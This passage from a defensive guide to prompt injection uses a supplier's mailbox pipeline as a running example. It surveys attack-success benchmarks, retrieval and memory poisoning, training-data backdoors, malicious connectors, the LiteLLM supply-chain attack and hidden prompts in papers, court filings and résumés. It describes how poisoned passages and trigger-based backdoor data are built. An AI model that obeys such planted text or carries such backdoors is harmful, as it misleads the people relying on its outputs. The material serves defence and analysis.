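As Anthropic says, its test conditions favour the attacker, who can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times. But in the coding test, the attacker had practised on older models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacks on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a public contest in which outsiders could attack the model directly.

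Opus 5 also did well on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that people wrote against other models in a competition, selected because they worked on several models. It therefore measures how well Opus 5 resists a fixed list of strong attacks.

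OpenAI's newer flagship shows a similar improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of the company's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier rate. On Gray Swan's attacks, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a third of the earlier rate. The two tests count success differently, which may explain part of the difference in improvement. Another likely reason is that OpenAI also used an automated attacker of the GPT-Red kind to train Astra, so the company's own test was closer to the attacks used in training.

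Astra's figures may not apply to other models with the same family name. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that indirect injection attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded against GPT-6 Sol nearly 3% of the time.

These percentages may not be comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's report and 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's. OpenAI's report used 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks and Anthropic's used 1,130. The order of models can also change. Luna was the most resistant version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's indirect tests but the least resistant in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, where attackers succeeded 43.9% of the time.

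Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages in a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models in which the attacker typed messages directly. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks spread over several turns. The system in the mailbox example handles one message at a time, so a sender can't build up an attack gradually. That will change if the supplier later adds the whole e-mail thread to the prompt.

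None of the agent tests covers the supplier's task. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying files or moving money. A model could resist every attack of that kind and still return "damaged" because a customer's message included a note that a clerk had confirmed the damage.

### Ten attempts, or a hundred

A low success rate for one attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues say these tests involved writing code, but the tests were probably the tool-use ones that Anthropic lists in its card for that model.

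If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

```
within 10 attempts:    1 - 0.953^10  = 38%
within 100 attempts:   1 - 0.953^100 = 99%
```

The reported figure for a hundred attempts is far lower, so attacks must succeed more often in some scenarios than in others. Suppose attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working in the rest. The overall success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them include some scenarios that are much safer than others.

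The results for Opus 5 operating a computer show the same pattern more directly. The attacker succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. Every success came in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. All 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios failed.

The supplier runs only one scenario, thousands of times a month. An attacker may write all year without success if that scenario resembles the safe ones, but if it resembles a weak one where 7.5% of attempts work, an attacker who sends 30 e-mails has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The supplier can't learn from the published average which kind it has, so it has to test its own prompt with its own categories, as a later section explains.

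Limiting how many messages one address can send slows an attacker down, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But neither helps if the attacker practises on a private copy of the system, as Lisichkin suggested for Gemini CLI, and sends only the message that worked.

### A hundred false alarms a month

Detectors are usually sold on the share of attacks they catch. For a mailbox, the share of honest messages they flag matters just as much. Suppose that 10 of the supplier's 10,000 monthly messages are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages:

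```
attacks caught:            10 × 0.95    =  9.5
honest messages flagged:   9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
```

The supplier would get about 109 alarms, and fewer than one in ten would be real. In a month without attacks, every alarm would be false. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but would normally let more attacks through.

The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the code deleted flagged messages, about a hundred honest customers a month would never get an answer. Having a clerk review the messages instead, at two minutes each, would take less than four hours a month, which is manageable at this volume. A company with a million messages would have some 10,000 false alarms to review. Clerks who almost never find a real attack are also likely to start approving flagged messages without checking them properly.

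The 95% detection rate is less dependable than the 1% false alarm rate. The supplier can measure false alarms on its own old mail, but the detection rate depends on what attackers write. Once an attacker has found a wording that the detector misses, all ten attacks can use it. Narisetty and colleagues report that a detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from honest text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another. It missed all of them after an adaptive change to the separator tokens alone.

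Combining filters with a resistant model can reduce risk considerably. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The company's older safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic says in an accompanying post, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

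How well Meta's PromptGuard detector works depends heavily on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that PromptGuard 2, combined with a second tool that checks what an agent is doing, reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time, though they didn't test this combination.

### Whether better models could solve the problem

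The results for Opus 5 reopened an old dispute. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the model nearly immune in Anthropic's software. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says the model is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Both rely on measured attack success rates, which have fallen quickly. The Decoder relies mainly on the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack worked.

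Others don't expect changes to the model to fix prompt injection completely. OpenAI has called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). David C and the leaders of OWASP's project tell owners to plan for some injections to succeed. They argue that, because of how language models work, training can make a model better at telling instructions from outside text but can't enforce the distinction.

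In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who lectures at Harvard, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper he cites for the impossibility concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but it is little help to anyone building with the models on sale today.

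The sceptics' argument doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A model could lack any guaranteed boundary and still fail too rarely to matter for many uses. Opus 5's results are also better evidence than the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned, because Anthropic tested against attackers who refined their methods as well as against lists of old attacks.

But the zero applies only with auto mode on; without it, 3.7% of browser attacks worked. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to beat two independent layers, one that checks what comes in and one that checks what goes out. This is a sounder design than two filters that read the same text, although Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could get past several defences at once by optimising against all of them together. The true success rate could also be slightly above zero, even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.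 A later section on testing shows how to estimate it.

Outside tests are less encouraging. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, but the strongest contrary evidence so far comes from a company that sells the model tested.

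The recent gains justify choosing a resistant model over a weaker one at a similar price, but not yet giving that model the payment key. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, someone who sent 500 different attacks would expect about one to work. The supplier can accept that rate if a successful attack only gets the sender a €38.90 refund that a simple lie would also have got, but it would be far too high if an attack could empty an account.

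## Stored documents, memory and third-party components

The redesigned mailbox system relies on more than the incoming message. The model that drafts answers to technical questions reads product manuals, and the code around it uses third-party packages. The supplier may later add a search over old tickets, notes on each customer, or a model trained on its own mail. An attacker who can alter any of these can plant text long before it takes effect, so checking the sender of the current message won't catch it.

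### How a few planted documents can decide an answer

Retrieval usually picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. A program called an encoder turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers. Software then scores each passage against the question, often by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and puts the highest-scoring few into the prompt. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A large store gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the passages closest to the question.

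*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for answering from retrieved text. Each planted passage had two parts. One resembled the target question, so that the search would find the passage, and the other was a short false account, written by a language model, that supported the attacker's answer. The attacker couldn't read the store or query the model that would answer, and in the simpler version knew nothing about the encoder.

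Five such passages per question, in a store of 2,681,468 texts, produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. On two other datasets the rate was 99% and 91%. On the first dataset, the passages needed both the question and the false account to reach 97%. Passages that only repeated the question were retrieved but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time, while false accounts without the question produced it 69% of the time.

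The test favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker had planted nearly all of them, so the model often had nothing else to read. The attacker also knew the exact question, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, a later attack that plants only one text per question and still beats earlier attacks in the paper's tests. That text has to outweigh the accurate passages retrieved with it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that CorruptRAG does this with a text stating that the correct answer is outdated and the false one is current. ToxicRAG's own attack adds a story of how the facts changed and cites several supposedly independent authorities. A model can't simply reject claims that information is outdated, because the supplier does revise its manuals.

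None of these texts has to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for injections has little to find. Defences built for retrieval help only partly. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, in which combinations of defences did better than single ones but still let some attacks through. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that defences could also introduce the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before. They ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. An overall attack success rate hides these new failures because they cancel out some of the prevented ones.

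For the supplier, controlling who can write to the store matters more than any of these defences. Outsiders can't easily change the product manuals, but if the supplier adds old tickets to the same search, anyone with an e-mail account can add text to it. Someone could send a few messages that ask about a bolt's tightening torque and mention a wrong figure, which the drafting model could later give to another customer.

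### Text stored today, acted on later

The ZombieAgent attack wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory. This is an example of memory poisoning, which means inserting a false fact or an instruction into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. This is dangerous because the agent may, weeks later, treat a sentence from a stranger's e-mail as the user's own preference.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later one.

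Researchers tested five open-source memory systems with sequences of AgentDojo tasks. In each run, they added an attacker's text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and counted how many later tasks the agent carried out as the attacker wanted. They had a language model refine the text through practice runs against each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Later tasks affected, mixed tasks and a full memory |
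|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. Part of the variation comes from how each system saves and looks up notes. Mem0 extracts facts from a session, and it dropped the original text in about four out of ten runs. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its search returns short statements of fact, which often omitted it.

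In the last column, the memory already held around 50 harmless conversations, which competed with the planted text. Every system had lower rates than in comparable runs that started with an empty memory, so tests on an empty memory probably overstate the risk to a system already in use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly attributes an earlier attack's reported success of over 70% on most datasets largely to idealised conditions. But a low rate per task can still add up over several tasks. With Memora, the attack succeeded on at least one later task in 45% of the runs that started with harmless conversations in memory.

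With the refined text, all five systems followed the attacker more often in later tasks than in the session where the text arrived. Mem0's rate was 21.0% in later tasks and 9.7% in that first session. Testing only the first session would have missed much of the problem.

Checking notes as the system saves them doesn't stop every attack. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing checks perform much worse when the attack is less direct than a plainly false entry. For instance, an attacker can plant several notes that are harmless until the system retrieves them together. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks, and that letting an agent save and retrieve notes freely makes it better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

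The best-documented cases outside research are advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opened the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and some used a free tool marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

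Microsoft counted attempts, but it is unknown how many changed a later answer, because the effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers aren't using the technique broadly yet and that most demonstrations come from researchers. That fits the other evidence, although a poisoned note leaves no malware behind and victims could easily overlook it.

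### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that make the model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and normally otherwise. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they can easily miss the backdoor.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted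 documents into the data. Each document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

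This is good evidence that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, at least up to that size, but much weaker evidence about the models a company would buy. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to notice, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action in a particular situation, would take more documents.

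Their tests of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples) are closer to the supplier's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger and scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

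The mailbox example doesn't use fine-tuning, so the risk would arise only if the supplier trained its reading model on past tickets. An attacker could send 250 messages in a month at about eight a day, but the 250 figure comes from the gibberish experiment and may be too high or too low for this task.

The attacker would also need each message to have the wrong label. If clerks choose the category after reading the case, they would have to make the same mistake many times. But if the labels simply record what the pipeline did, every false damage report that contained a particular unusual phrase and led to a refund would train the model to connect that phrase with "damaged". The supplier should therefore train only on labels that a clerk has checked, and limit how many examples can come from one sender.

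### Connectors that carry instructions

Agents reach other systems through connectors. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent. Software puts each tool's description into the prompt so that the model can decide when to use the tool. A connector's publisher can therefore write text that the model reads before any customer's message arrives. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. Agent skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task, leave even more room for hidden instructions.

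The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and 0% ran code on installation or import. These percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged as suspicious, not of all the components it analysed. They suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss a lot.

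Snyk, another security company, examined a whole collection of skills and found a critical problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%. But it counts exposed passwords as critical problems, along with malware and injection, so careless authors account for some of that number. Both companies sell products that look for such problems.

Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Publishers ran 67% of the servers on their own machines, where customers can't check what code is running. Of the servers Ox judged malicious, which is presumably the group this figure covers, 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so a buyer who looked only for suspicious changes would have missed them.

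A connector that runs on the user's machine carries another risk, because its configuration can include a command that starts it. Ox Security showed that a malicious configuration could run any command on the host, and criticised several makers of MCP software for calling this behaviour "by design". Whether or not it is a flaw, a configuration file from an unknown source deserves as much suspicion as a program would.

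A reputable provider can send instructions too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent used Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some calls returned a long text addressed to the agent instead of the usual answer. The text included a request for the computer's login name, the public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task and instructions.

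Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered this measure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. It didn't explain why even a single request with the tool's identifying string produced the same text. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

The technical details come from one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce them, but the company's statement confirms the main point. The developer also checked that the response came over a connection with Alibaba's valid certificate, but a certificate only proves where a text came from and is no reason to obey it. In the mailbox example, the code should read only the status and the few fields it expects from the payment provider, and never paste an error message into a prompt.

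### LiteLLM: a stolen key and an ordinary update

A compromised package can steal secrets without fooling a model. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library for calling models from many providers, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that only appeared to be LiteLLM's. Willison (2026) notes in *24th March 2026* that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malicious code, even if no program used the package.

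*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a separate project's scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code for security problems. LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of Trivy to fetch, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers took these passwords and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

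The LiteLLM maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably more accurate. Even the maintainers advise anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours that day to check whether they were affected. Many of the downloads would have come from automated builds, so the number of affected organisations must be smaller.

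A bug in the malware happened to shorten the attack. Trend Micro (2026) reports that people noticed the malware because the bug started endless copies of a process and crashed their machines.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was latest. LiteLLM's official ready-packaged image was safe because it fixes the version of every component. A lock file gives the same protection because it lists the exact version and checksum of each package, and the installer rejects anything else.

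A lock file doesn't help on the day someone updates it, so PyPI also recommends a waiting period. For example, an installer can ignore any release less than three days old. That would have kept out both LiteLLM versions and the malicious release of another package, telnyx, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. However, the wait also delays security fixes unless someone lets them through by hand or with a scanning tool, and it helps only if others find the malware before it ends. Security researchers scan new releases regularly, but in this case crashing computers also helped reveal the malware.

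In May, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported a later attack involving malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official library of the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't use that library. Leaving unnecessary packages out of a pipeline reduces the number that need monitoring.

### An inventory for the mailbox

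The map of the pipeline also needs rows for everything that affects its behaviour but isn't part of a message. Some rows in the table below apply only if the supplier extends the pipeline.

| Component | Who can change it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | Technical staff | A colleague approves each new version, and the old one leaves the store |
| Old tickets | Customers and clerks | Only answers that a clerk wrote and a colleague checked become searchable |
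| Notes on customers | The reading model, under the influence of customers | Fixed fields only, with an origin and an expiry date |
| Training examples | Customers, and whoever sets the labels | Labels checked by a clerk, and a limit per sender |
| The model | Its provider | A fixed version where the provider offers one, and new tests before a change |
| Packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who steals a maintainer's keys | A lock file with checksums, and a three-day wait for updates |
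| Connectors | Their publishers | A person reads the descriptions at installation and after every change |

Suppose the supplier wants to remember which language a customer prefers. An entry could look like this:

```
{"customer": "anna.brandt", "field": "reply_language",
 "value": "German",
 "origin": "customer message, 15 September",
 "expires": "15 March"}
```

The model proposes only the value, which the code accepts only if it is on a list of languages. The code fills in the other fields. There is no field for free text, so a customer can't plant a sentence that a later prompt would repeat, and no field that marks someone as a trusted buyer exempt from checks. If the supplier later discovers an attack, it can use the origin field to find and delete everything from the same sender.

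Code can also check connectors for changes. It stores a checksum of each tool description that someone has approved, compares it with the current description's checksum every time the pipeline starts, and stops if the two differ. This catches a changed description but not changed code on a publisher's own server, so a connector that runs there should receive only data that the supplier would willingly give the publisher.

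Keys need the most care on a workflow platform such as n8n, which stores the logins for every service its workflows connect to so that they can run unattended. A flaw in the platform, or a malicious package installed on it, can expose all of these logins at once. If the marketing department runs its newsletter on the same installation as the refunds, a malicious add-on for the newsletter could reach the payment key. The supplier should run the refund workflow on a separate installation, with accounts that no other workflow uses, and leave the payment key in the small separate program that enforces the refund limits.

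The supplier should also keep a list of which keys each installation holds and how to replace them. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. With separate installations, the supplier could replace a handful of keys in an afternoon, whereas a shared installation might hold the whole company's logins.

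## Pipelines that score, screen and summarise

A pipeline that only scores job applications has no payment key and sends no letters, but an applicant can still attack it to get a higher score. Similarly, an author might attack a reviewing pipeline to get a good review, or a litigant might attack a court's software to get a favourable summary of the case. A reference monitor would have nothing to block in the job application pipeline, because the model calls no tools and is expected to produce a score. The manipulated score is within the permitted range, so the next step accepts it.

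Attacks like this are older than chat models. In the late 2010s, researchers fooled text classifiers by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. For example, an altered film review still read as negative to a person, but the classifier labelled it positive. Finding the right words usually took a program many tries, whereas an attacker can ask a general language model for the result they want.

### Papers with a message for the reviewer

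Academic conferences rely on volunteer reviewers, some of whom paste the papers into a chatbot. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that in June 2025 hidden instructions were found in several papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before review. The instructions told any language model reading the paper to review it favourably. *Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, a blog post, puts the number of papers in the dozens.

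The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models. Willison (2025) quotes ICML's statement that this ban didn't excuse the authors, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer shouldn't take it. The post also reports that ICML's policy now bans such text and that offenders can have their papers rejected without review.

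*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how ICML's 2026 organisers used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. They hid text in every submitted PDF telling a model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. This caught 506 people and 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. The true number of offenders is probably higher, because the method was public knowledge for most of the review period and anyone could delete the phrases.

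The organisers' trial run matters more to someone building a pipeline. Shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models they tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Models may be less likely to obey a hidden demand for top marks than a request to include two harmless phrases, but the hidden text clearly reached the models and changed what they wrote.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planted similar text in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden text. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Hidden text in a file is therefore weak evidence about who put it there. For instance, a recruitment agency might add hidden text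 while reformatting a résumé, without the applicant knowing.

It is less clear how much the cheating authors gained. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had various models write 1,000 reviews of papers from a 2024 conference. Very simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* tested a hidden prompt of the kind found in 2025 but couldn't show an effect, because the model praised the paper even without it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise in average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but its author saw no change when the model was told to write critical comments.

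These results conflict less than they seem to, because a judge that passes nearly everyone leaves an attacker little to gain. Such a judge is also useless. Anyone testing a scoring pipeline should compare each manipulated file's score with the original file's, since a high score alone doesn't show that the attack worked.

### Court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined a worker's lawyers 10% of the sum claimed, about R$84,250, for white text in their petition. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the text contained instructions for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Those instructions would suit software drafting the defence better than software working for a judge. The defendant never filed a defence, so the text had no effect, but the court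 held that filing the petition with the text in it was enough to complete the offence.

Sagin writes that the judge found the text while examining the file, whereas Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, says the court's own AI system found it. Other Brazilian cases followed. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated him. *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that a lawyer was fined in Salvador after a court's AI tool detected a hidden prompt, though the monitor labels that summary as AI-generated.

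In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in Connecticut used tiny white type to hide instructions for any AI system to agree with his filing and treat an earlier ruling by a clerk as an error. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space on the page. The plaintiff said he was auditing the court's use of AI. But Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) reports that he kept hiding text after the court warned him, including on the morning of his hearing. He called the later messages jokes.

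The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so no ruling was affected. On 6 August 2026 the judge punished the attempt by making the plaintiff file on paper from then on, but let the case continue. Paper filing is also a sensible technical measure, because white text doesn't show in print and a scan of the page contains only what a person could see. The plaintiff reasonably objected that light grey text might survive scanning.

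When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. Asked about the hidden text, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was only one test, and the hidden command was crude. The court cases found so far probably also involve clumsy attempts, because a sentence written to look like part of the argument leaves no suspicious gap on the page. Smith thinks the most likely victim is the opposing lawyer, who may run every incoming document through a summariser.

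### A fair-looking summary

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the country's courts, warns that a hidden instruction can produce a summary that looks impartial. Its guidance, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2026), distinguishes this from a leak. A filter can search an output for passwords or for words that only a judge should write, but a slanted summary contains no such text to find.

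The Council recommends that a summary cite the document, page or passage behind each point. A reader can then check any statement that looks doubtful. Citations help much less with omissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in a system that recommends products from customer reviews, where quotations can support what it writes about the product it recommends but may not show why it did not choose the others.

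Suppose the supplier adds a model that summarises long e-mail threads for the clerks who decide on refunds above €50. A customer who has already accepted a replacement part could try to get the model to leave that out. Every sentence in the summary would still be true and have a source, but the clerk, who reads the summary to avoid reading the thread, might well approve the refund. As in Barracuda's invoice example, the attacker is trying to influence a person's next decision. The supplier can reduce this risk by having ordinary code copy earlier refunds and replacements from the order record and show them next to the summary, where the customer's text can't remove them. The summary could still omit something that exists only in the thread, such as a clerk's promise.

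### Résumés that ask for an interview

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés from a commercial screening company. Around 1% contained hidden injections, and the share had risen over the previous year or two. The study also found that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many pipelines first extract facts into fields and then score only the fields.

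*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of language models as résumé screeners. The researchers collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, and matched each profile with up to five suitable jobs. Each model rated the pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of text to the profiles: a direct instruction, invisible keywords copied from the advertisement, invented experience, or text that manipulated the job description. They tried each kind in four parts of the profile, which gave 16 versions of the attack.

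Some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, though any rise in the rating counted as a success, even from no match to a potential match. The defences stopped only a minority of attacks, and an employer using them would turn away more honest applicants. A warning in the prompt reduced successful attacks by 10.1% and increased wrongful rejections by 12.5%. Training the model to recognise foreign instructions did slightly better, reducing successful attacks by 15.4% and increasing wrongful rejections by 10.4%. The two together reduced successful attacks by 26.3%.

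Barach reports a much better result for tags that mark the résumé as data. In his test, the tags alone stopped every attack, while filters alone let 16.7% through. But he tested 104 synthetic résumés on a simulated screener, a program written to obey only instructions outside the tags. A real model may also obey instructions inside them, and Nasr and colleagues beat this type of defence more than 95% of the time.

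In his test, the only texts that got past his filters were visible on the page, where a recruiter might notice them. This makes the attack harder, because hiding text from recruiters makes it easier for code to catch. However, a false claim to have managed a warehouse for six years looks normal even though it is visible.

### Eight files out of 400

Suppose the supplier advertises for a parts clerk and receives 400 applications. A model scores them and the top 20 go to a manager. Eight weak applicants have added text that gets them full marks:

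```
share of all applications:   8 / 400 = 2%
share of the shortlist:      8 / 20  = 40%
```

A small amount of cheating can have a large effect on a ranking because the manipulated files that succeed end up at the top. At the 1% rate that Barach cites, a pool of 400 would contain four manipulated files, which would take a fifth of 20 places if they all worked. Barach also cites experiments in which self-promotional text helped most when the candidates were similar and few others used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

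Scoring each application in a separate model call, as in the map-reduce pattern, stops one résumé from lowering the others' scores. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious résumé can still raise its own score. The eight honest applicants who should have come 13th to 20th therefore still lose their places, even though their own scores are correct.

The pattern works better for product reviews than for résumés. If a model reduces each review to a few fixed labels and code then counts the labels, one manipulated review among hundreds has little effect on the totals. An applicant sends only one résumé, so no others dilute the effect of a manipulated one.

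In this example, reading the 20 shortlisted files solves the problem. The manager finds eight people with full marks and no relevant experience, removes them and takes the next eight from the list. A fairly good candidate who cheated would be harder to spot. Reading the shortlist also wouldn't reveal good applicants whom the model had wrongly marked down, whether because of someone else's text or through an ordinary error. Their files are among the 380 rejected, and the manager would discover the problem only by checking a random sample of those.

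### Making a score harder to fake

The easiest improvement is to score only the text a human reader would see, as with the supplier's e-mails. Sagin explains that optical character recognition (OCR) can do this for a PDF because it reads an image of the page instead of the stored characters. OCR doesn't remove visible lies or instructions, and it can misread a date in an honest application.

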